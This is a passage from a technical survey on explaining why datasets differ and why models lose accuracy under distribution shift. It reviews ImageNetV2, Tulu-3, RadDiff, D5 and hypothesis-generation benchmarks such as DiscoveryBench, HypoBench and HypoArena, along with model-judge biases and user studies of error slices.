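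Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. We flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. These seem to match the rigged ones, but if we flip them again, about half will land tails. Similarly, the candidate images from Flickr were generally worse than the original ImageNet images, which people had already filtered for quality. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an original image with the same score, so its true selection frequency was probably lower.

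The researchers tested this by showing each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although in the original measurements the new images had scored slightly higher (73% against 71%). They also repeated the selection process with five annotators per image instead of ten, and the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because adding noise changed the result in the predicted direction.

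They then split the drop as described above, grouping by selection frequency. Of an average loss of 11.7 points, they attribute 8.1 to the lower selection frequencies and leave 3.6 (±1.5) unexplained. The split depends on how they correct for the remaining noise in the annotators' answers. Two simpler methods left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained, so the lower selection frequencies explain about half the drop even on the least favourable estimate.

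This account is compatible with Recht and colleagues' view that the new images are harder, and adds a reason why. It may also overlap with VisDiff's description. An annotator might hesitate to apply the label "dining table" to a photograph of friends at a restaurant, so photographs with people could have lower selection frequencies. Both explanations would then account for some of the same lost accuracy, and we couldn't add their contributions together.

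*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more recent explanation, based on how models are scored. Many images show several objects, but the usual test accepts only one label. A model that answers "plate" for a photograph labelled "dining table" is marked wrong even if both are visible. The paper reports that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original test set. Under the usual scoring, the 315 models it tested lost 6 to 14 points. Accepting any valid label reduced the drop to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

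The main weakness is that the additional labels for the two test sets came from different projects. If ImageNetV2 was labelled more generously, that alone would raise both its share of images with several labels and models' scores on it. An earlier estimate, based on 1,000 images from each set, found a much smaller difference in that share, 34.4% against 30.0%. The size of this difference strongly affects how much of the accuracy loss it can explain. If models were 25 points less accurate on images with several labels under the usual scoring, a 32-point rise in their share would lower accuracy by 8 points, but a 4.4-point rise would lower it by only 1.1. Anzaku and colleagues also find that some of the gap remains when they compare images with the same number of labels.

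Engstrom and colleagues' explanation therefore has the best support so far, but it does not rule out the other two. To compare the three directly, researchers would have to record selection frequency, style, and number of valid labels for the same images and adjust for all of them together.

### Descriptions followed by a test

A stronger test of a described difference is to change the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Jiang and colleagues did this with the stock phrase "I hope it is correct", which they found in the training data of Tulu-3, a model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, sparse autoencoder features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt often occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the reply. When they read these examples, they found mathematics problems whose answers contained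 the phrase.

They narrowed the pattern down to five properties of the prompt, then wrote new prompts that varied in these properties and gave them to Tulu-3. The model had learned the phrase and tended to use it when a problem had several parts and involved a character. This held to some extent even for programming questions. Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase.

The researchers controlled the prompts, so this is good evidence about what triggers the phrase. The evidence that Tulu-3 learned the phrase from these training examples is also strong, but less direct, because the researchers didn't retrain the model without those examples. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training answers. Using the phrase is harmless and isn't a loss of accuracy, but the same kind of test could show whether a described property causes errors.

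Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to study how a classifier can guess a patient's race from a chest X-ray, something doctors can't do. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then compared the X-rays of White and Asian patients on which the classifier was more than 95% confident.

The descriptions of White patients' X-rays included the positions of implanted ports and breathing tubes. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions emphasised normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on how hospitals treat patients and take X-rays rather than on anatomy. They connect this with William Lotter's earlier finding that the way X-rays are taken affects how well models can predict race.

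This is much weaker evidence than the Tulu-3 test, because the researchers never checked whether the classifier used any of these properties. They could have tested this by covering the tubes and ports, or comparing patients with the same devices, and measuring whether its predictions changed. The classifier could have relied on something else that the selected images had in common. The groups may also have differed in age or illness. Shen and colleagues match patients by age and sex elsewhere in the paper, but describe no such matching here.

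The descriptions don't clearly rule out anatomy either. Those for White patients also included a large hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and overinflated lungs with a flattened diaphragm. These are signs of disease and may have nothing to do with race, but they are features of the body rather than of how the X-ray was taken. The descriptions give useful properties to test, but they don't yet explain the classifier's predictions.

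### Explanations without sentences

Some methods explain a shift by showing examples or changes in the data instead of writing descriptions. Babbar and colleagues measure how important each feature is for prediction in each dataset, then look for the examples to remove from one dataset to make these importances as similar as possible. A user can then study what those examples have in common.

Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, so Babbar and colleagues average each feature's importance over all models that are nearly as good as the best one. This makes the explanation more stable, but it describes what models could learn from each dataset, while an engineer usually wants to know why one particular model has become less accurate. For images and sound, Babbar and colleagues instead compare typical examples, called prototypes. If an engineer also measures the model's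 accuracy on images similar to a prototype, those images can serve as a group in the split above.

Kulinski and Inouye's mapping, which moves the old data onto the new, could support a more direct test. An engineer could move only one column of the old data, such as income, then rerun the model and measure the change in accuracy. This assumes that the correct labels stay the same when income changes, which often won't be true. Babbar and colleagues also object that the method needs two datasets of equal size and explains only shifts in averages. The method could therefore miss incomes becoming more unequal while their average stays the same.

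### Shifts in what users ask

Chatbots face a similar problem when new users arrive or existing users change what they ask for. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured the shift and its effect on performance in 192 settings. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and divided its prompts by time, user type, and location.

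In each setting, the researchers fine-tuned one model on prompts from one group, such as users in Tokyo, and another on prompts from the test group, such as users in California. Both models started from the same base model and answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answers. To measure the shift, they used MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that is close to 1 when two collections of text are similar. Two random samples of prompts scored 0.96. The table shows results averaged over three base models.

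| Prompts differ by | Settings | Similarity (MAUVE) | Mismatched model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%. This is the share of comparisons the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose nearly every comparison even if its answers are only slightly worse. For shifts over time, the mismatched model's loss rate was only 7 percentage points higher than its win rate.

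The size of the shift also predicts the loss of accuracy poorly across the three types of setting. Prompts differed less between types of user than between time periods, yet the accuracy losses between types of user were about twice as large. Within the time settings, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and testing widened, but this is only a correlation.

The design of the tests may explain part of the contrast. In the time settings, both models trained on prompts from the early months, and the better-matched model also had more recent ones. In the other settings, the two models trained on entirely different groups. Frequent users also tended to reuse templates, so a model trained on the same group may have seen almost the same prompts as those in the test. The researchers kept training prompts out of the test, but this wouldn't necessarily remove prompts that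 differed by only a few words. These near-copies could help explain why mismatched models won only 1 to 2% of comparisons.

The researchers read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and had more detailed formatting instructions, while prompts from different places varied in language and culture. Their example from Paris is in French, although they had restricted the data to English. These descriptions are plausible, but nobody tested whether they account for the losses. A simple next step would be to label the test prompts for each property, such as "gives detailed formatting instructions", and compare the loss rates for prompts with and without it.

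### Omitted variables

Even a measured accuracy gap doesn't show that the described property causes the errors. Suppose ResNet gets 60% of cluttered images and 75% of other images right, whether or not they contain people. If 60% of images with people are cluttered but only 40% of images without people are, its accuracy will be 66% with people and 69% without. This is about the gap that Dunlap and colleagues measured, even though people have no effect in this example. If a new dataset contained more portraits against plain backgrounds, we would expect lower accuracy from the description, but accuracy would rise.

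The usual remedy is to adjust for clutter, but this is possible only if someone has recorded it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when such a variable is missing. They consider an engineer who has labels for old texts but not for new ones, and who estimates performance on the new texts by giving more weight to old texts that resemble them. The estimate will be wrong if the datasets also differ in ways that the model's representation of the text doesn't capture. These include differences outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and differences in the text that the model loses when it turns the text into numbers. A description loses far more, since it records only whether it is true of each text.

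Lin and colleagues show that the size of the error in the estimate is at most

$$\rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Here *C*<sub>Y</sub> measures how much the omitted variables would improve predictions of the model's errors, and *C*<sub>D</sub> measures how much they would help to tell the datasets apart. ρ measures how closely these two effects are related. The last two factors, σ and ν, can be estimated from the data. σ is larger when the recorded variables predict the model's errors badly, and ν is larger when the datasets are less alike. For example, if ρ = 1, *C*<sub>Y</sub> = *C*<sub>D</sub> = 0.3, σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.2, the estimated error rate could be off by up to 4.3 percentage points.

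As with a single description, an omitted variable matters only if it both differs between the datasets and affects the model's errors. Nobody can measure ρ, *C*<sub>Y</sub> or *C*<sub>D</sub> without the missing variables, so Lin and colleagues suggest using the available variables to judge which values are plausible. For example, an engineer could leave out a known variable and see how much the estimate changes, though an unknown variable could still matter more.

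*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) describes a way to divide a change in performance among several causes, but it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In a synthetic test with a wrong graph, the method divided the change between two causes in proportions that depended on how much the relation between inputs and labels had shifted. The right graph isn't obvious for a description like "photos taken from Instagram", because style, people, clutter and the annotators' choices may all influence one another. Editing the images, as Jiang and colleagues varied their prompts, would avoid some of this difficulty if the edit changed only the property in question.

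## Scoring relevance to a user's goal

A description can be valid, and even explain a loss of accuracy, without answering the question that prompted the comparison. The earlier example "achieves higher scores" is true of high-scoring essays but useless to someone studying their style. Similarly, "contains news from 2008" is true but useless to someone asking how news topics changed between 2007 and 2008. A verifier would accept both descriptions because it only checks whether they are true.

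The D5 system that Zhong and colleagues built in 2023 includes the user's goal in the proposer's prompt but doesn't give it to the verifier. The goal covers where the texts come from, how the two sets were produced, who the user is, and what they want to understand.

### Relevance, novelty and significance

To find out whether the goal helped, the researchers rated descriptions from 0 to 2 on three scales. Relevance is how directly a description bears on the goal. Novelty is how hard the description would be to think of, for example whether a rater could come up with it in five minutes from the goal alone. Significance is how much the user would gain from learning it. The table shows the researchers' examples.

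| Scale | What the user wants | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | To learn which writing style convinces readers | "write in first person" | "use the word 'I'" | "argue for abortion" |
| Novelty | To improve an airline's flights | "mention a language barrier with the crew members" | "complain about the crew members" | "contain more negative language" |
| Significance | To improve a product sold on Amazon | "says the wrench is missing" | "asks for a more durable product" | "accuses the team pushing out a bad product" |

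Raters assume that each description is true, so "something can travel faster than light" counts as meaningful, however implausible it is. This lets researchers rate descriptions before anyone has checked them, but it ignores the size of the difference. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that "discuss economy" would be a far more significant finding about the 2008 news with a difference score of 0.99 than with 0.0000001.

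The scales also don't penalize repetition. D5 sometimes returned overlapping descriptions, such as one about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. Each could get full marks, although the user learns only one thing from the two.

### A planted difference beside a more obvious one

SynD5 is a benchmark of 300 problems with known answers that tests whether a system uses the goal. GPT-4 and Claude wrote the texts to specification, for example a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. The two sets in each problem differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. For example, if the goal is to learn how the topics differ, set A might be about sport and in English, and set B about art and in French. Language is then a distractor, and it separates the sets perfectly, whereas the planted topic appears in 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts.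 A system that ignores the goal will tend to answer "is in English", which is true but counts as wrong.

The table shows how often Claude v1.3 judged a system's answer to have the same meaning as the planted difference. Systems with a verifier returned their highest-scoring candidate, and systems without one returned a random candidate. The proposer text-davinci-003 is a version of GPT-3.

| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
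|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

With a verifier, adding the goal raised GPT-4's accuracy from 15% to 27%. Adding the verifier raised accuracy even more, which is a little surprising because a perfect verifier would score the distractor at least as high as the planted difference. The goal can therefore help only by stopping the proposer from listing the distractor. A further check to remove irrelevant candidates before the ranking might have raised accuracy well above 27%.

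The marking was also strict, since many planted topics were narrow and the judge was instructed to count "sports" as merely related to "sports team recruiting new members". When related answers counted as correct, GPT-4 scored 53% with the goal and 43% without it. In another version, with *New York Times* articles that differed in topic and location, it scored 55% with the goal and 28% without. The goal helped in every version, but the gain for GPT-4 ranged from 10 to 27 points.

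These results are from 2023, so they are better evidence that a goal and a verifier help than of how a system built on late-2026 models would score.

### Who decides what is relevant?

SynD5's goals are simple because its texts can differ in only a few ways. OpenD5, the collection of 675 real comparisons, has no known answers, so people have to judge the results. Zhong and colleagues took 100 problems with different goals, and for each one text-davinci-003 proposed two descriptions with the goal in its prompt and two without it. Three of the researchers then rated all 400 descriptions for relevance, without knowing which prompts had included the goal.

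When the model was given the user's goal, 79% of its descriptions got the full 2 points for relevance, compared with 52% without the goal. The share rated irrelevant fell from 32% to 12%. Average novelty rose from 0.97 to 1.24, and average significance from 1.05 to 1.56. All of these descriptions were unchecked candidates, so some of the relevant ones may have been false.

The three raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for relevance, 0.46 for significance and 0.37 for novelty, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, each rater gave higher marks overall with the goal on all three scales, so the average improvement is not due to one person's taste.

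The researchers also had crowdworkers and three language models rate relevance. The last column shows how closely each group's ratings followed the researchers' own.

| Raters | Average with goal | Average without goal | Rank correlation with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.68 | 1.20 | |
| Crowdworkers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Claude v1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
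| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.45 |

Every group gave higher ratings when the prompt included the goal. But the crowdworkers' ratings of individual descriptions were almost unrelated to the researchers', and their ratings rose only a quarter as much. Such ratings can show which of two systems is better on average over hundreds of descriptions, but they are much less reliable for choosing the most relevant description for one user.

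Zhong and colleagues relied on their own ratings because crowdworkers can be careless, and many now use language models to do their tasks. But the researchers' ratings aren't an ideal standard either, because they wrote the goals themselves by reading papers and guessing what experts might care about, and they had no research expertise in most of the fields outside machine learning. They compare their rating instructions to peer review guidelines, because reading such guidelines isn't enough to make someone an outstanding reviewer.

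### Adjusting for what the researcher already knows

Users often know beforehand which differences they aren't interested in. Xu and colleagues let them specify these as covariates, known properties of each text such as its year or policy area. In one of their examples, mentioning national parks helps predict a US politician's party, but largely because public land is unevenly distributed across the states.

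In an invented version, 30% of speeches by politicians from western states mention national parks, compared with 2% of speeches by other politicians, and these rates are the same for both parties. If 70% of party A's speeches and 30% of party B's come from western states, "mentions national parks" is true of 21.6% of A's speeches and 10.4% of B's. Its difference score is 0.112, although the parties don't differ within either region.

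Xu and colleagues add covariates to HypotheSAEs, at the step where a regression selects sparse autoencoder features. They group the texts by their covariates and subtract each group's averages:

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

Here *z* is the activation of feature *m* in text *i*, *y* is 1 if the text comes from A and 0 if it comes from B, and *g* is the text's group. A regression on the remaining values can only find differences within groups, so the national parks no longer appear in its results. The researchers also weight the texts so that rare groups count as much as common ones.

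This doesn't work if a difference changes direction between groups. If A mentions schools more often than B before 2011 and less often afterwards, the two effects cancel out. The researchers then keep the original values and add the product of each feature and each covariate to the regression, so that a feature can have a different effect in each group. The drawback is that there are many more features to choose from, and many of them are almost always zero.

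Both methods were tested on the summaries of US Congress bills mentioned earlier. Each comparison covered six topics, and within each topic A and B had different subtopics, such as mental health in A and the drug industry in B. The methods had to find the differences within three social policy topics and ignore those within three topics about government and the economy. In the harder versions, social policy became rarer in A and more common in B. A separate test used differences that reversed in 2011. The table gives the similarity between the descriptions and the planted differences on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs.

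| Method | A is 50% social policy | 35% | 20% | Reversed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a random group of texts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Prompting GPT-4.1 with covariate labels | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Regression without covariates | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Subtracting group averages | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Subtracting and reweighting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
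| Adding products | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Naming examples of the exact contrast | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Subtracting and reweighting came close to the best possible score in the first three tests. The ordinary regression did about as badly as naming random texts when social policy was rare in A. GPT-4.1 did even worse, although it had the same covariate labels in its prompt, so giving a model the labels isn't enough for it to score well.

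The comparison gives the reweighted method an advantage. The covariates mark each social topic separately but put all the government and economy topics in one group. Weighting the four groups equally therefore gives three quarters of the total weight to social policy, which contains the three target differences. A user can legitimately express an interest this way, but the ordinary regression had no information about which differences were the targets.

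Users also need to know their data well enough to choose a method, because the method that did best in the first three tests was useless when the differences reversed.

Xu and colleagues used expert ratings for a test without known answers. They compared Republican and Democratic speeches in Congress, with a covariate that separated policy discussion from procedural talk. They also compared mathematics lessons in which teachers dealt well or badly with students' errors, with a covariate for how much the teachers had to manage behaviour. Two scholars in each field rated how helpful the descriptions were, from 1 to 5. Descriptions found only by the reweighted method averaged 3.10, and those found only by the ordinary regression averaged 2.50.

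The two methods mostly found the same things, so each average covers only five descriptions, or ten ratings, and the gap between the averages is a total of six points across those ratings. One example from the lessons does show the intended effect. The ordinary regression found that teachers used "management language to enforce compliance", while the reweighted method found that they prompted students to explain concepts to one another.

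Adjusting for covariates excludes known explanations, but it doesn't specify the user's goal. It wouldn't rule out the description "achieves higher scores", and it can't account for anything the researcher hasn't thought of.

### What later benchmarks count as a good finding

Later benchmarks mostly test "hypothesis generation", which includes comparing datasets but also covers other ways of explaining data. Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoveryBench*, reward a system for reaching a known answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, also reward hypotheses that help a model to classify new texts. HypoArena, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, introduced, rewards good ideas about what to investigate before the answer is known. (This is a different Zhong from the one behind D5.)

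| Benchmark | What the system receives | What counts as a good finding |
|---|---|---|
| SynD5 | Two sets of texts and a goal | It matches the planted difference that bears on the goal |
| OpenD5 | Two sets of texts and a goal | It is valid, and raters consider it relevant |
| DiscoveryBench | Data tables and a goal | It matches the reference answer |
| HypoBench | Texts with labels | It matches the planted rule, or helps to label new texts |
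| HypoArena | The facts of a case without the conclusion | A model judge prefers it to another system's answer |

DiscoveryBench has 264 tasks from published research and 903 synthetic ones. One task asks how urban land use affected the spread of different introduced plants in Catalonia. The score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = \text{context} \times \text{variables} \times \text{relationship}$$

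The context is where or for whom the claim holds, and it scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The variables score measures how much the answer's variables overlap with the reference's. The relationship scores 1 if it is exact, 0.5 if it is too broad, and 0 if it is wrong. The final score is the product of the three, so an answer with the right context, a variables score of 0.8 and a relationship that is too broad would get 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

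The best system scored about 25% on DiscoveryBench using language models from 2024. *AstaBench* (2025) included DiscoveryBench in a larger set of tests for research agents.

Relevance needs no separate rating here, because the researchers wrote each goal to have only one right answer. For the same reason, a system gets no credit for an unexpected finding, even if it is more useful. Some answers are also easy to guess. On the tasks drawn from published research, Llama 3 scored 11.5% without seeing the data and 18.9% when it wrote a program to analyse them. It may have memorised some of the papers or produced answers that were likely in general.

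Scoring against a fixed reference answer can also penalise true claims. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) addresses this with OpenHypBench, which generates data from causal mechanisms that are known to the evaluator but hidden from the system. The evaluator can then check a claim against the mechanism even if nobody planted that exact claim. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) notes that most tests on empirical data lack such a fully specified mechanism. Knowing the mechanism helps an evaluator judge whether a claim is true, but not whether a user would care about it.

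HypoBench contains 194 real and synthetic datasets. On the synthetic ones, the score is the share of the true features that a system finds, multiplied by how accurately it describes their effects. A system that finds three of four features and averages 0.8 on their effects gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The best score was 93.8% on the simplest datasets, but it fell to 38.8% when the rules combined several conditions, such as a student's grades, publications and family background.

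On real texts, Liu and colleagues give the hypotheses to a language model and measure how accurately it labels new texts. The highest accuracy on texts from an unfamiliar source was 78%, compared with 69% when the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was given only a few labelled examples. They call this accuracy practical utility, but it is closer to validity. For example, HypoGeniC's description of disappointed diners would help a model predict restaurant ratings, but the restaurant's owner would learn very little from it.

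Liu and colleagues prioritize explanatory power because they consider interestingness secondary and often subjective. They also report GPT-4o's ratings of novelty, plausibility and clarity, each from 1 to 5. Hypotheses drawn only from existing research averaged about 4.2 for plausibility and 2.1 for novelty. Those from a method that repeatedly revised its hypotheses to fit misclassified examples averaged about 3.7 for plausibility and 2.8 for novelty. No method scored highest on both.

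Another experiment suggests why novelty is difficult. It used a college admissions dataset with the rules reversed, so that students with an F in mathematics got in instead of those with an A. Most models still found the simple rules, but they averaged below 15% on the more complex ones. The method seems to work best when the truth is roughly in line with the model's prior, but users probably need it most for surprising findings.

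### Cases rebuilt from finished reports

HypoArena more closely matches the situation of someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Its 988 cases come from research papers, financial reports, accounts of computer failures, and accident investigations. A language model agent rewrites each document to keep the facts but leave out the conclusions. Another agent checks that the rewritten case doesn't reveal the conclusions and still contains enough information to support them. Experts reviewed 60 cases, and 92% met every criterion.

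The system being tested proposes one or more explanations, with evidence or ways to test them. A model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, then compares two systems' answers to the same case on how well the explanations fit the facts, how insightful they are, and how well the evidence supports them. It also compares lists of explanations on their breadth, distinctness, and usefulness to an investigator. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a statistical model turns the results into ratings.

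Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average rating (1654), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (1653) and GPT-5.4 (1631). All three scored above the reference explanations, which came from the finished documents and averaged 1591. So the judge often preferred other explanations to the ones the experts had reached. This may be reasonable, since a broad list of possible causes can be more useful at the start of an investigation than the one that turns out to be right. But it means a high rating doesn't show that a system found the right explanation. The finished accident reports could also be used to test whether a system's list included the cause that investigators eventually identified.

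The judge also scored answers directly from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, 95 to 98% of these scores were 4 or higher, so they barely distinguished good systems from mediocre ones. Having the judge pick the better of two answers avoids this problem but doesn't show whether either is good enough to use.

Experts made the same comparisons as the judge on 1,500 pairs of answers. The resulting rankings of systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, which means that experts and judge put about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order. In biomedicine the correlation was only 0.53, which means they agreed on the order of about 77% of pairs. These figures are for whole systems, averaged over many cases, so the judge could still disagree with experts fairly often about a single answer.

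### When a model judge prefers generated text

Model judges are more reliable when they have a reference answer. In DiscoveryBench, GPT-4 extracted and compared the parts of an answer correctly 94 to 99% of the time, depending on the step. When GPT-4 rated relevance in OpenD5, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.45 with the researchers' ratings. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but deciding whether two statements mean the same thing is easier than judging whether a statement is relevant to a user's goal.

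*Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge the quality of catalogue entries without reference answers. Each entry summarises a single dataset for people searching for data, rather than describing differences between datasets. Four small language models wrote entries for 252 datasets published by London's public authorities. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, rated these entries and the publishers' own on eight qualities, including a clear purpose, plain language and openness about limitations.

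The judge rated the generated entry higher than the publisher's for 73% to 93% of datasets, depending on which model wrote the generated entry. Publishers' entries are often short and incomplete, so some of this preference may be justified. But Gan and colleagues warn that a model judge may favour long, complete-sounding prose like its own, and may mark down a short entry that is accurate and adequate.

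Another part of the study supports this warning. The models wrote entries from the title alone, from the title and column names, or from the title, column names and sample rows. The table shows how the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, changed as the models received more information.

| Writer | Adding column names | Then adding sample rows | Total change from title alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.073 | +0.031 | −0.042 |
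| Qwen 3 8B | −0.221 | +0.022 | −0.199 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.158 | +0.060 | −0.098 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.136 | +0.115 | −0.021 |

All four models got slightly lower ratings when given part of the data than when given only its title. For a dataset called "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", Llama's entry based on the title alone described the data as offering a "comprehensive understanding" of the factors affecting children in low-income households. Its entry based on the column names and sample rows described two tables with codes for categories of financial participation. The second entry is less appealing, but someone deciding whether to download the data would learn more from it.

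The drops are small partly because column names made the writing more technical, which can be a disadvantage for readers. But a writer who has seen only a title has to guess at details such as how often the data are updated, and the judge's ratings didn't establish whether those guesses were right. The judge's preference for generated entries may therefore partly reflect how well informed they sound, and it isn't evidence that they are accurate or help anyone find data.

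The same problem could affect descriptions of dataset differences. If a judge is given only the goal and a fluent, specific description, it may rate the description as significant even if it's false. Checking validity first would remove that error, but it wouldn't show whether the judge's ratings of significance match the user's. Gan and colleagues also didn't ask the people who search these catalogues which entries they preferred.

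## Whether the descriptions help the people who use them

Raters can only guess whether a description would help someone. To find out, researchers have to give people a system's output and check what they do with it, and few have done so. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt, and studied whether error slices help people work out where a model fails.

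### Fifteen students and 180 hypotheses

The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They then picked out 20 groups of photographs with each of three methods. The first was Domino, and the second was PlaneSpot, which is similar but uses the tested model's internal activations instead of CLIP embeddings. For the third, a baseline, they drew photographs at random from those where the model had missed the object.

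Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of photographs. For each group, a student saw 20 photographs with the model's errors marked and wrote one hypothesis about where the model does badly, for a total of 180 hypotheses. For example, all three students who saw one group wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza.

Johnson and colleagues then tested each hypothesis by using CLIP to search for photographs of the same object that fit the description. They checked the matches by eye and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. They could test only 136 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for the other 44.

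About half of the 136 were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

These percentages depend on how the researchers found the test photographs. CLIP tends to retrieve clear pictures, which are easier for a model to recognise. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers therefore repeated the check twice more. The first time, they compared the matching photographs with all photographs of the object instead of 100 typical ones. The second time, they also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone. The table gives the share of hypotheses that were correct.

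| Search | Compared with | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 typical photographs | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Ordinary | All photographs | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Changed | All photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Domino came first every time, so the ranking is fairly reliable. But estimates of how far to trust a hypothesis based on Domino's groups range from 53% to 89%.

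Earlier researchers had often judged such systems by whether the images in a group had something obvious in common. The students marked which of the 20 photographs fitted their hypothesis. On average, about 13 fitted for Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with 9 for random errors. But a good fit didn't predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two systems.

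For example, suppose a model misses the giraffe in 100 of 500 photographs. Zebras also appear in 100 of the 500, and the model misses the giraffe in 20 of those, which is its usual error rate of 20%. A system that groups similar errors may put those 20 photographs together. All of them fit the description "giraffes with zebras" and the model got all of them wrong, so a viewer will naturally conclude that zebras are a problem. The viewer doesn't see the 80 photographs with zebras that the model got right.

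A verifier would catch this mistake. Zebras appear in 20 of the 100 errors and 80 of the 400 correct answers, so the difference score is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The students had no verifier, and one wrote that it would have helped to see other images from the dataset. Their results therefore measure how often unchecked hypotheses are right. A system that checks its descriptions on all the data should do better if its verifier is accurate.

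Three students saw each group. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they wrote three different ones for 30%. The researchers counted two hypotheses as equivalent if either of two annotators judged them to be, so agreement would have been even lower under a stricter rule. A system that prints a single description doesn't show users that several others may fit the same images equally well.

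The findings probably apply to engineers who inspect groups of ordinary photographs, since the students had some training in machine learning and recognising subjects such as giraffes takes no special expertise. They may not apply to radiology, where a specialist could notice things that a student would miss. The students also spent less than five minutes on each group and didn't have to make any decisions about the model. Most importantly, people wrote the hypotheses, so the study measures how well the groups help a person write a correct description. It doesn't show whether a language model would do better or worse.

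### When a model writes the description

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* includes a test of Domino's automatic captions. The researchers collected new images that matched each caption and measured how often an image classifier failed on them. They did the same for topics that people had found with AdaVision, a tool that helps people search for a model's failures. The table gives average failure rates for two classifiers, the stronger of which is ViT-H/14.

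| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's captions raised the failure rate by only 5 to 10 points over the object's name. These averages also leave out captions that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", or didn't mention the object. Those made up 62% of the captions from templates and 33% of the captions from the captioning model.

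The students did much better with Domino's groups than these captions would suggest, so the captions may have been the problem. But the classifiers and images were different, and ViT-H/14 made few errors for any method to find. Current models would also write better captions than these, which date from 2022, but they might still make the mistake about giraffes and zebras, because better wording doesn't fix a misleading group.

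AdaVision's users had an advantage over the students, because they could check a description on new images and change it. Forty people with graduate-level training tested models for 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and for the same time with a plain image search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. This is partly because AdaVision retrieves more images like the failures already found, so the number of different problems is more informative. Twelve of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics with AdaVision, compared with one person using the plain search. Participants also rated the difficulty of the work lower with AdaVision, at 3.05 out of 5 compared with 4.10.

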